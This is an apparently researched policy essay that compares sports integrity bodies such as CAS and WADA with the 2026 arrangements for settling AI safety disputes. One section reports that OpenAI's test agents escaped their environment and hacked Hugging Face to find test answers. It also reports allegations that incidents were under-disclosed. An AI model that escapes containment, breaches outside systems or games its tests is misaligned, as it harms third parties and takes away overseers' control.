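# Lessons from sports integrity bodies for independent adjudication of AI safety disputes

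## How sport judges rule-breaking

Sports integrity bodies investigate and judge rule-breaking in sport, from doping to corruption among officials. Most of the international ones are private and have no police, but their rulings can end careers or strip athletes of Olympic medals, and governments have agreed by treaty to support part of their work. For about forty years, the people who run sport have tried to make its judges independent of athletes, federations and governments, with mixed success. Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. When a company is accused of breaking a safety rule, or wants to release a model that others consider dangerous, someone has to decide who is right, and the people who know the most about the model usually also have the most at stake.

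### The bodies and why they exist

Each sport has a federation, the private body that governs it worldwide: FIFA for football, World Athletics for track and field. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) runs the Olympic Games and leads the wider Olympic movement. Until the 1980s, an athlete in a dispute with a federation could complain to that federation or go to a national court. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in its *History*, a court judgment could arrive after the athlete's career had ended, and sporting rules came to mean different things in different places.

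The International Olympic Committee (IOC) created the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, which opened in 1984. Juan Antonio Samaranch, then IOC president, wanted a quick, flexible and inexpensive way to settle disputes. A working group under Kéba Mbaye, an IOC member and International Court of Justice judge, chose arbitration, in which private judges replace a state court and give a binding ruling. The IOC acted at least as much because sports bodies distrusted ordinary courts as because athletes distrusted federations. *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* (Pavot, 2025) describes the plan as an internal body that would settle disputes "quickly and discreetly". Athletes gained a regular route of appeal only after 1991, when the equestrian federation became the first to write CAS into its statutes. CAS opened 76 cases in its first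 ten years and had handled more than 12,000 by the end of 2025. Since 1994 the International Council of Arbitration for Sport (ICAS) has run CAS in place of the IOC and appointed its arbitrators.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) came out of distrust of sport itself. The IOC had tested athletes since the late 1960s, but each federation kept its own rules. At the 1998 Tour de France, the authorities seized large quantities of banned drugs from the Festina cycling team. DW's *What is WADA and why does it have an image problem?* (2025) reports that no Festina rider had tested positive by then, so sport's own tests had missed the doping.

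The IOC called a world conference on doping in Lausanne in February 1999, hoping to regain its lead on the issue, but government ministers used the occasion to attack its record. The IOC had wanted an anti-doping agency under its own leadership. Instead, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) became a Swiss foundation that governments and the Olympic movement fund and govern equally. WADA writes the common rules, the World Anti-Doping Code, and accredits the roughly 30 laboratories that analyse samples. It also checks whether federations and national agencies follow the rules. Under a 2005 UNESCO convention, which now has 192 member states, governments undertake to put the Code into effect at home. The 2021 edition applies until the end of 2026, and the next starts on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia.

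National anti-doping organisations do much of the daily work of testing athletes and bringing cases, each in its own country. Pavot distinguishes between common-law countries, which tend to use a private non-profit, and civil-law countries, which tend to use a quasi-public authority. The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), for example, is a non-profit. The last stage of review is the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, which can set aside a Court of Arbitration for Sport ruling on narrow grounds.

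Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021), athletes must accept the anti-doping rules to compete. This includes accepting the rules under which their appeals go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), so an athlete who refuses the tribunal cannot compete.

### One case, from sample to court

Erriyon Knighton, an American sprinter, came fourth in the Olympic 200 metres in Tokyo and again in Paris. CAS set out the history of his doping case day by day in its award.

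On 26 March 2024 Knighton gave a urine sample at an out-of-competition test in Gainesville, Florida. USADA's *Everyone does their part* describes the standard procedure, in which the athlete picks a collection kit, checks it for tampering, and divides the sample between an "A" and a "B" bottle. A WADA-accredited laboratory in Salt Lake City analysed the A bottle and found epitrenbolone, which the body makes from trenbolone. Trenbolone is an anabolic steroid that American farmers may legally give to cattle, and the case came to depend on that fact.

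USADA then took over, since the organisation that orders a test normally runs the case that follows. On 12 April it told Knighton of the result and suspended him provisionally. He asked for the B bottle to be tested, and on 30 April USADA reported that it matched. On 28 May USADA charged him. A charged athlete can accept the proposed sanction or ask for a hearing before an arbitrator with no ties to the agency. According to USADA's *Results Management Resources*, an athlete who does not respond within a set period receives the sanction automatically. If the athlete, the agency and WADA all agree, they can skip the first hearing and go straight to CAS.

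Knighton asked for a fast hearing, and a single arbitrator heard the evidence on 14 June and ruled on 19 June. The arbitrator found that Knighton had broken the rules, because doping is an offence of strict liability. A banned substance in the sample is enough, and nobody needs to prove intent. But an athlete who can show "no fault or negligence" escapes a ban. Knighton said the substance came from an oxtail dish from a Florida bakery, and the arbitrator believed him. USADA, which had prosecuted the case, accepted the result, and Knighton ran in Paris that summer.

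The Code allows appeals by organisations that took no part in the original hearing. Besides the athlete and the agency that brought the charge, the federation and WADA may appeal, and so may the IOC where the Olympics are affected. Rival athletes who would gain a medal from a disqualification may not. World Athletics appealed on 8 August through lawyers from its Athletics Integrity Unit, which the federation set up but which runs its own investigations. WADA followed six days later. Both asked for a four-year ban. In *Statement by Travis T. Tygart in Response to Appeal of Erriyon Knighton Case*, Tygart, who heads USADA, calmly called the appeal "the system at work".

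An appeal to CAS is a fresh trial, in which the arbitrators owe no deference to the earlier ruling and the parties may bring new evidence. The two appellants together nominated one arbitrator, Knighton nominated another, and a third, from the staff of the Court of Justice of the European Union, presided. Much of the argument at the two-day hearing in Lausanne in June 2025 was about quantities. The meat that USADA had analysed contained 0.1 nanograms of trenbolone per gram, a legal level in the United States. Knighton's urine contained a little over one nanogram per millilitre. One of WADA's experts, Christiane Ayotte, considered contamination from the meal statistically impossible.

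The panel sided with the appellants. It did not accept that oxtail was likely to contain enough trenbolone to cause the positive test, and it imposed a ban that, by the Associated Press's (2025) count, runs from September 2025 to early July 2029, with credit for the more than two months Knighton had already served. It cancelled his results only from 26 March to 12 April 2024, so he kept his fourth place in Paris. Both sets of arbitrators agreed that he had committed a violation, but they disagreed about whether the meat was the likely cause, and that disagreement made a four-year difference to his ban.

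Knighton could still go to the Swiss Federal Tribunal (Citius Mag, 2025), though such challenges often fail. Sportlegis, a sports law site, has followed a biathlete whom CAS's first-instance doping division suspended for four years in October 2020 over suspicious blood values. The athlete lost twice at the tribunal and then lost the appeal at CAS. The tribunal does sometimes intervene. In January 2026 it annulled an award that had cost an American gymnast an Olympic medal, according to Mondaq's *Swiss Supreme Court Upholds Request for Revision of CAS Arbitration Award*.

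### Six jobs, fewer bodies

The Knighton case involved six distinct jobs. They are easy to confuse, because one organisation often holds several.

| Job | What the holder does | Who did it in the Knighton case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | Writes the rules and the list of banned substances | WADA |
| Tester | Collects and analyses samples | The sample collectors and the Salt Lake City laboratory |
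| Investigator | Gathers evidence and checks explanations | Mainly USADA, which had the meat analysed |
| Prosecutor | Brings the charge and argues for a sanction | USADA, then World Athletics and WADA |
| Adjudicator | Decides whether someone broke a rule and what follows | A single arbitrator, then three at CAS |
| Reviewing court | Can annul the ruling on narrow grounds | The Swiss Federal Tribunal, if a party goes there |

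WADA wrote the rule, accredited the laboratory, and then asked CAS for the ban. Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) identify five roles for WADA: it legislates, advises, monitors compliance, prosecutes on appeal and, in a few matters, decides. The Code also presumes that WADA-approved methods are scientifically valid, so an athlete who disputes the science must overcome that presumption against an opponent that helped decide what counts as good science.

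Still, there is a decent argument for letting WADA prosecute. A national agency may be too lenient with a star from its own country or get a case wrong, and then neither the agency nor the athlete has reason to appeal. If only those two could appeal, the oxtail ruling would have been final. Walsh and colleagues do not want to take this role away, but they object that WADA exercises it without a stated test. Public prosecutors in many countries must ask whether a case serves the public interest before they pursue it. The Code sets no such requirement for WADA when it seizes a sample or negotiates a settlement.

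Sport has been stricter about separating accuser from judge. Even at the first hearing, the Code requires an "operationally independent" panel, which roughly means that nobody who worked on the case may sit on it and nobody from the accusing organisation may interfere. For appeals inside a country, it also requires "institutional" independence, meaning the panel must be entirely outside the accusing organisation. WADA itself has little power to decide disputes. It can settle which of two agencies should handle a case, for example, but the losing agency can appeal even that decision to CAS. Testing has also begun to move away from the federations. Since 2018 an International Testing Agency has collected samples for federations and the IOC, and Pavot says the reason is to avoid conflicts of interest.

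The Knighton case suggests that if a new field could separate only two of the six jobs, they should be prosecuting and judging. The same body wrote the rules and brought the charges, which was awkward for the athlete, but he still got two hearings before people who worked for neither side. If the prosecutor had also been the judge, he could have appealed only to the court, which does not normally rehear the facts.

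### Independence and capture

An adjudicator is independent when neither the parties nor anyone else who gains from the outcome can steer the ruling, whether by picking the judges, paying them, instructing them or intimidating them. A tribunal can be independent of one party but not another, as a case brought by the German rider Elmar Gundel showed in the early 1990s. The equestrian federation had suspended Gundel for three months over a doped horse. CAS cut the suspension to one month, and Gundel appealed to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, arguing that CAS was not a real court. In March 1993 the judges found that CAS was independent enough of the equestrian federation, but that its ties to the IOC were open to question. The IOC was then paying CAS's running costs and controlled its statutes, so CAS would have looked much less independent in a case between an athlete and the IOC.

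Commercial capture is control or influence over a body by those who profit from its decisions, with or without bribery. Before WADA existed, a federation that caught a famous athlete doping damaged the event it was selling to broadcasters and sponsors, and it paid for the test and possibly for a lawsuit afterwards. Pavot says concern for sport's image often drove those early controls more than any real will to protect athletes did. That motive is hard to prove, but the incentive is clear, and the Festina case is consistent with it.

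Political capture is control or influence by a government, or by an organisation's own leaders. East Germany is the most extreme case in sport. Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility* recounts how doctors and coaches there gave athletes the steroid Oral-Turinabol without explaining what it was. An East German official who tested those athletes honestly would have exposed the state, the official's own employer. In 2019 WADA banned Russia from international competition over another state-sponsored doping scheme. The anti-doping system is weakest against this kind of pressure. CAS can ban an athlete, and WADA can act against a country's sports bodies, but Pavot notes that no international court has a clear path to try the government behind them.

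## Who rules on AI safety disputes now

AI has no counterpart to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Depending on what a dispute is about, the company that made the model, a government official or, if somebody sues, a judge decides whether the model is safe.

In a release dispute, a company wants to put a new model into use and someone objects. In a compliance dispute, someone accuses a company of breaking a safety law or its own published safety commitments. A liability dispute is about who is responsible after something has gone wrong. CAS hears sport's rough equivalents of these, from eligibility to doping charges, but AI disputes go to different forums depending on their type, and some have no forum.

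### Whether a model may be released

The developer normally decides AI safety disputes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on the largest frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They must publish how they handle serious risks, but they do not need permission to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains the reasoning. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check the claims.

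The federal government has also begun to take part in release decisions, though the terms are unclear. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a June executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which certain developers share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. Developers may have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. That same month, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's actions excessive.

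The White House says it finalised a review framework on 1 August. That month, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the details under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments to get them. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's complaint that the administration had described the framework only in general terms and had not disclosed its contents, the participating companies or its legal basis.

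Allen goes further and says that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the government would presumably reply that participation is voluntary. Outsiders cannot check either version. In sport, anyone can read the Code and the list of banned substances, so Knighton knew what USADA had to prove, and a journalist could have worked out whether the arbitrators applied the rule correctly. A developer in the federal scheme may know the criteria, but nobody else can tell whether officials apply them evenly. Allen also notes that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies for refusing certain uses of their technology. If officials wanted to favour one developer over another, a secret review would make that easier.

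Four nonprofits have asked a California court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems.

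The nonprofits also say that the threat forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This claim matters because a private plaintiff under this law must show that it lost money or property, and the case could fail on that point before a judge considers AI risk. If the case survives, the judge will have no ready-made standard for deciding when a model is safe enough. The plaintiffs have asked for a halt to five companies' work at once, not a ruling on whether one model has adequate safeguards, which is the sort of question a specialist panel could answer.

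### Whether a developer broke a law or its own promise

SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model would get a risk tier from one to three for each danger, with precautions set for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning tiers to any of them. The Midas Project says the company has broken the law at least three times this year.

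OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in that framework. OpenAI sees the newer document as explaining how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four dangers.

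An arbitrator could probably settle this dispute in a couple of weeks. The documents are public, the two sides seem to agree on most facts, and the main question is whether one framework can substitute for the other. But the Midas Project has nobody to take it to. Only the state attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and if he chooses not to, the accusation goes no further than the press. SB 53 gives no outside body a right like the one World Athletics and WADA each had to appeal when USADA accepted the oxtail ruling.

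New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws, with a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. These laws also let each company write its own rules and leave the state to decide whether to sue.

### Who answers for an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what it believed was a sealed environment. AI agents got out, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test.

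SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is how the state laws define a critical safety incident, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, must involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

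Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, used the same general statute as the nonprofits. He opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and on 16 November sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He also argues that the company is a public nuisance, a legal category for interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

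OpenAI says Bonta is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by each misleading statement. Bonta's other requests matter more. He also wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, repayment of money it obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations.

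California's lawsuit against OpenAI is before a neutral judge whom neither side nominates, which is one advantage over sport's arrangement. The difficulty is getting the facts to that judge in time. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Attorney General Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have examined incidents of this kind, but neither has the power to make a company hand over evidence or to rule on who was at fault.

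A case like this can also easily take years, and OpenAI put out three releases between June and September. A ruling on the models of July 2026 may come too late to matter, as court judgments once did for athletes, because those models may no longer be in use.

### The European Commission

The European Union has given most of the jobs to a single body, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

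The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which would put this kind of testing outside its scope.

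If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will gather the evidence, make the accusation and decide the case. It will also make the first decision on the research exemption, and so on the limits of its own power. The AI Act requires it to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The court's review is much fuller than the Swiss Federal Tribunal's review of CAS awards. But the Commission would still be both accuser and first judge, a combination that has also drawn criticism in sport.

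### The six jobs in AI

The jobs from the Knighton case fall to these bodies in AI. The first three columns of bodies concern the United States.

| Job | Release of a model | Breach of SB 53 or a published framework | The Hugging Face incident | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | The developer; federal agencies, through an undisclosed framework | California's legislature, but the developer writes its own framework | California's legislature, through general business and nuisance law | EU legislators, with guidance from the Commission |
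| Tester | The developer; federal agencies, for models that developers share | The developer | OpenAI and Hugging Face, each on its own systems; METR | The developer; the Commission, if it chooses |
| Investigator | Unclear | The attorney general | The attorney general | The Commission |
| Prosecutor | Nobody, unless private groups sue | The attorney general | The attorney general | The Commission |
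| Adjudicator | The developer, sometimes under federal pressure | A state judge, if the attorney general sues | A state judge | The Commission |
| Reviewing court | A federal court, if a developer sues the government | California's appeal courts | California's appeal courts | The Court of Justice |

Release is the weakest column because a developer can write the standard, run the test and judge the result. When the government steps in, nobody outside knows how the decision is made. In the two California columns, the accuser and the judge are separate, as they should be, but the attorney general, an elected politician, decides whether a case reaches the judge.

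### Auditors without a tribunal

In 2026, legislators have focused mostly on the role of those who test AI systems. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 9 September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state approves to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

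As of December 2026, California's SB 813 is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law's framework voluntary and says it falls under the state's Government Operations Agency. An earlier version, which an Assembly committee analysed, would have created a state commission for AI standards and safety. McNerney's summary of the final law lists working groups on safety standards but no commission.

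AB 1405 adds some discipline for auditors. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of a March 2026 version, lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a process for reporting misconduct to the agency. If the signed law kept these provisions, someone could complain about a bad auditor. Neither law would help a developer and a competent auditor who simply disagreed about a model.

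Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. But it has no licensing system for the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California, by contrast, will approve auditors but does not require developers to hire them.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sort their developers by size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10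 billion in AI spending, would also face an assessment by a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

These verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. This is much harder than the question about the oxtail, on which two sets of arbitrators disagreed, so competent verifiers will sometimes disagree with developers and with each other.

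The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. A developer might complain that its verifier was exaggerating a risk to protect its own licence, and sometimes the developer would be right. The bill provides for panels of outside experts, but they would advise on granting and revoking licences, not hear such complaints.

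The second gap concerns independence from government. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, which is a decent guard against commercial capture. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes licences. A verifier could therefore be independent of OpenAI and still depend on the administration for its existence, much as CAS was once independent of the equestrian federation but not of the IOC.

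The bill has not become law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-November Swenson reported that Congress had still not regulated the technology. If this Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats will control. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts most.

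### A FINRA for AI

The idea with the most support among company leaders copies the way the United States regulates stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms, writes rules for brokers and enforces them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. This kind of body is called a self-regulatory organisation.

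In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on this pattern. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The industry would pay for staff and computing power, and the federal government would oversee the body. Claims Journal reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised the plan, although Altman and Musk are usually bitter rivals.

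The White House was considering a similar plan that month, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but Donald Trump had not yet seen it. The officials involved wanted to reassure Wall Street about AI's cyber risks and give developers something more predictable than June's interventions. They had not made clear who would fund the regulator, which tests it would run, or what exactly the SEC would do.

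Neither plan seems to have got much further. The framework the White House finalised on 1 August was the voluntary review. In November, Swenson was still saying that the president had so far encouraged companies to police themselves but was open to more guardrails.

Neither plan, as reported, includes a process like FINRA's for resolving disputes. A broker whom FINRA accuses of misconduct can have a hearing before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The loser can appeal to a separate FINRA council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA employs both the prosecutor and the hearing officer, so the two roles are not fully separate, but an accused broker has an established way to contest the charge. In July the AI plans had a funder, a supervisor and a board of experts to review models, but no way for a developer, or a critic of one, to contest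 the experts' findings.

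## Who pays

Under the plans modelled on FINRA, AI developers would pay for the body that reviews their models. Sport's integrity bodies already depend on money from the people they police, and the government that owes WADA the most in dues has not paid for three years.

### WADA's formula

Half of WADA's money comes from the Olympic movement, with the IOC paying on behalf of the federations. The other half comes from governments, which decided among themselves how to split it. European countries pay 47.5% of the governments' half and Asian countries 20.46%, according to Athletics Illustrated, a running magazine. The Americas, Africa and Oceania pay the remaining 32% or so. The largest government contributors are the United States, at about $4 million for 2026, and Canada, at about $2 million. Benin and Botswana each owed $1,365, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3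 million* (2026).

A country's contribution to WADA depends on how many elite athletes it has. Vaughan and Ordway point out in *The US has exposed the World Anti-Doping Agency's precarious funding model* that the biggest payers therefore tend to be the countries with the most doping cases for WADA to examine, and they name Russia, China and the United States. Ordway has long compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

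After the 2014 Sochi Olympics, WADA had to pay for a long investigation into Russia's state doping scheme while it was short of money. It could hardly ask Russia, one of its biggest funders, to finance an inquiry into itself, so it looked for private money for the first time. Russia kept paying its dues even though WADA had declared the Russian anti-doping agency non-compliant. Athletics Illustrated puts those dues at $700,000 to $900,000 a year from 2016 to 2019 and more than $1 million a year from 2020 to 2022. Russia has more recently fallen behind because of sanctions, banking restrictions and a disagreement over how to calculate its share.

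The IOC matches what governments pay, so a dollar that a government withholds can cost WADA two.

### Money for CAS

ICAS, the council that runs CAS, had revenue of 24.2 million Swiss francs in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The parties to cases paid 13.7 million (57%), the Olympic movement paid 7.5 million (31%) for general running costs, and FIFA paid 2.5 million (10%). ICAS spent 11.1 million on arbitrators' fees.

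This differs greatly from the arrangement that troubled the Swiss judges in the Gundel case, when the IOC paid the running costs. The 1994 agreement that created ICAS also has an unusual clause in which the Olympic bodies promise to fund ICAS "to the extent that will be determined by the ICAS", so on paper ICAS sets the amount. That amount was 7.5 million francs in both 2023 and 2024. ICAS may have been content with it, or its power may be weaker than it looks, since the same Olympic bodies name most of its members.

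An athlete may not be able to afford the fees charged to the parties. ICAS runs legal aid funds, which helped in 61 of the 88 applications it considered in 2024, and it hears some cases without charging the parties.

The tribunal has little to fall back on if a funder leaves. At the end of 2024 its cash and other short-term assets exceeded its short-term debts by about 4 million francs, or two months' spending. Most of the cash was advances that parties had paid for cases still in progress. If ICAS changed nothing else, the 4 million would last about 19 months without FIFA's payments and about six months without the Olympic movement's. Six months is less than the ten that Erriyon Knighton waited between World Athletics' appeal and his hearing. ICAS could raise fees or borrow, but it would have to decide quickly.

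### The American refusal

American officials first suggested withholding dues from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2020, according to *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials* (Pells, 2026). They withheld them after reporters revealed in 2024 that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive in 2021 but were not suspended, because WADA accepted China's explanation that the cause was contamination.

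Joe Biden's administration did not pay the United States' 2024 dues of $3.6 million to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) by the deadline of 31 December 2024, Front Office Sports reported. Under WADA's statutes, a country that has not paid cannot be represented on its executive committee or foundation board, so Rahul Gupta, then the White House drug policy director, lost his seat on the executive committee. Donald Trump's administration withheld the 2025 dues as well.

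On 3 February 2026 Trump signed a spending law that included $3.7 million for WADA but withheld it until an audit "by external anti-doping experts and experienced independent auditors" shows that WADA's executive committee and foundation are doing their duties. The money can still be released, although Steptoe (2026), an American law firm, calls the stop permanent.

WADA refused within days. Its president, Witold Bańka, listed the audits the agency already undergoes and told reporters at the Winter Olympics that "the contribution is not conditional", according to the Associated Press. Sara Carter, Gupta's successor, replied that the United States would not "be bullied or manipulated" into paying.

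In March WADA's executive committee considered a stronger penalty, which would bar government officials from major sporting events if their government voluntarily withheld its dues. Read literally, the rule could have kept Trump away from the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. WADA's spokesman said the rule would not apply retroactively, so the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics would be exempt. Pells, who had a copy of the proposal, found no such exemption in it and noted that neither event had happened yet. WADA had also told European officials that it could implement the rule "without due delay".

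The idea predates the American refusal. WADA had discussed unpaid dues since 2020, and a working group that included governments took up the problem in 2022, when the United States was still paying. In 2024 Gupta led the executive committee in rejecting a version of the ban. WADA has since removed a plan for fines, which had raised legal problems. On 17 March 2026 the committee postponed its decision until September, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *WADA delays decision over potential ban of Trump from major sporting events* (2026). WADA was still weighing the ban when *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) was published on 30 November.

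The United States was hurt by its empty seat in September, when the executive committee unanimously decided that from 2027 a host country's anti-doping agency may not plan the tests at an Olympics or choose which athletes to test. For the Los Angeles Games, that agency is USADA. Carter asked the IOC president to intervene, complaining that WADA had told committee members to keep the text secret. Her government had learned of it only as an observer at a European meeting, according to Ma and Wang's Chinese-language report for Xinhua (2026).

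By late November the United States owed WADA $11,425,221 for 2024, 2025 and 2026. The harm is hard to judge, partly because WADA's account has changed. eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* reported that in February Bańka called the agency "financially very stable" and that WADA said extra money from other governments had made up much of the gap. But by November, according to Carveth, Stuart Kemp, who runs WADA's operations, was warning the board that the risk and audit committee considered finances the greatest danger to the agency, and that WADA had already cut some of the research funding planned for 2026. WADA had also run a $3.1 million deficit in 2024 and left some jobs unfilled in 2025. The board still approved an 8.5% larger budget for 2027.

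### Accountability or coercion

American officials describe the refusal as ordinary oversight. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Failure to Testify*, Tygart wrote that when funding countries look into the misuse of taxpayers' money "it isn't politics, it's called accountability". He wants WADA to accept the kind of compliance audit it requires of others. Steptoe reports that WADA kept the swimmers' case even from its own executive board, so a government with a seat there might not hear of such decisions.

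The refusal also has support from both American parties, and two administrations have carried it out, so it is hard to attribute to one president alone.

WADA responds that dues are an obligation, and that if every government attached conditions "it would lead to chaos", as The Sun Malaysia quoted the agency in February. WADA notes that PwC audits its finances every year and that an independent investigation cleared its conduct in the swimmers' case, though WADA appointed the investigator. Its director general, Olivier Niggli, argues in Swimming World's *World Anti-Doping Agency Tables Funds Withholding Discussion* (2026) that athletes suffer most when governments withhold money.

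The two sides mean different things by an audit. PwC can confirm that WADA's accounts are accurate without learning why WADA chose not to appeal the swimmers' case, and Congress wants to know about such decisions. The Americans have the better argument on this point.

Their method is harder to defend, because the law names no neutral party to decide whether an audit has shown enough. The government that owes the money can therefore keep it whatever the auditors find. WADA also supervises USADA and appeals against American athletes, as it did against Knighton. Washington's published demand is for an audit, not a particular verdict, which counts in its favour. But a government angry about a verdict could withhold its dues in the same way and give the same reason.

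WADA's proposed ban has a similar defect, because it would punish officials for a budget dispute by keeping them out of stadiums. Gupta called it "ludicrous". The IOC used comparable pressure when it made Utah accept a contract clause that lets the IOC move the 2034 Winter Games if the United States does not fully respect WADA's "supreme authority".

An escrow account would have avoided much of this. The United States could have paid its dues into an account that neither side controlled, and an outsider both sides had agreed on could have released the money once an audit of WADA's decisions was complete. WADA would have faced scrutiny, and the United States would have had no financial reason to prolong the dispute.

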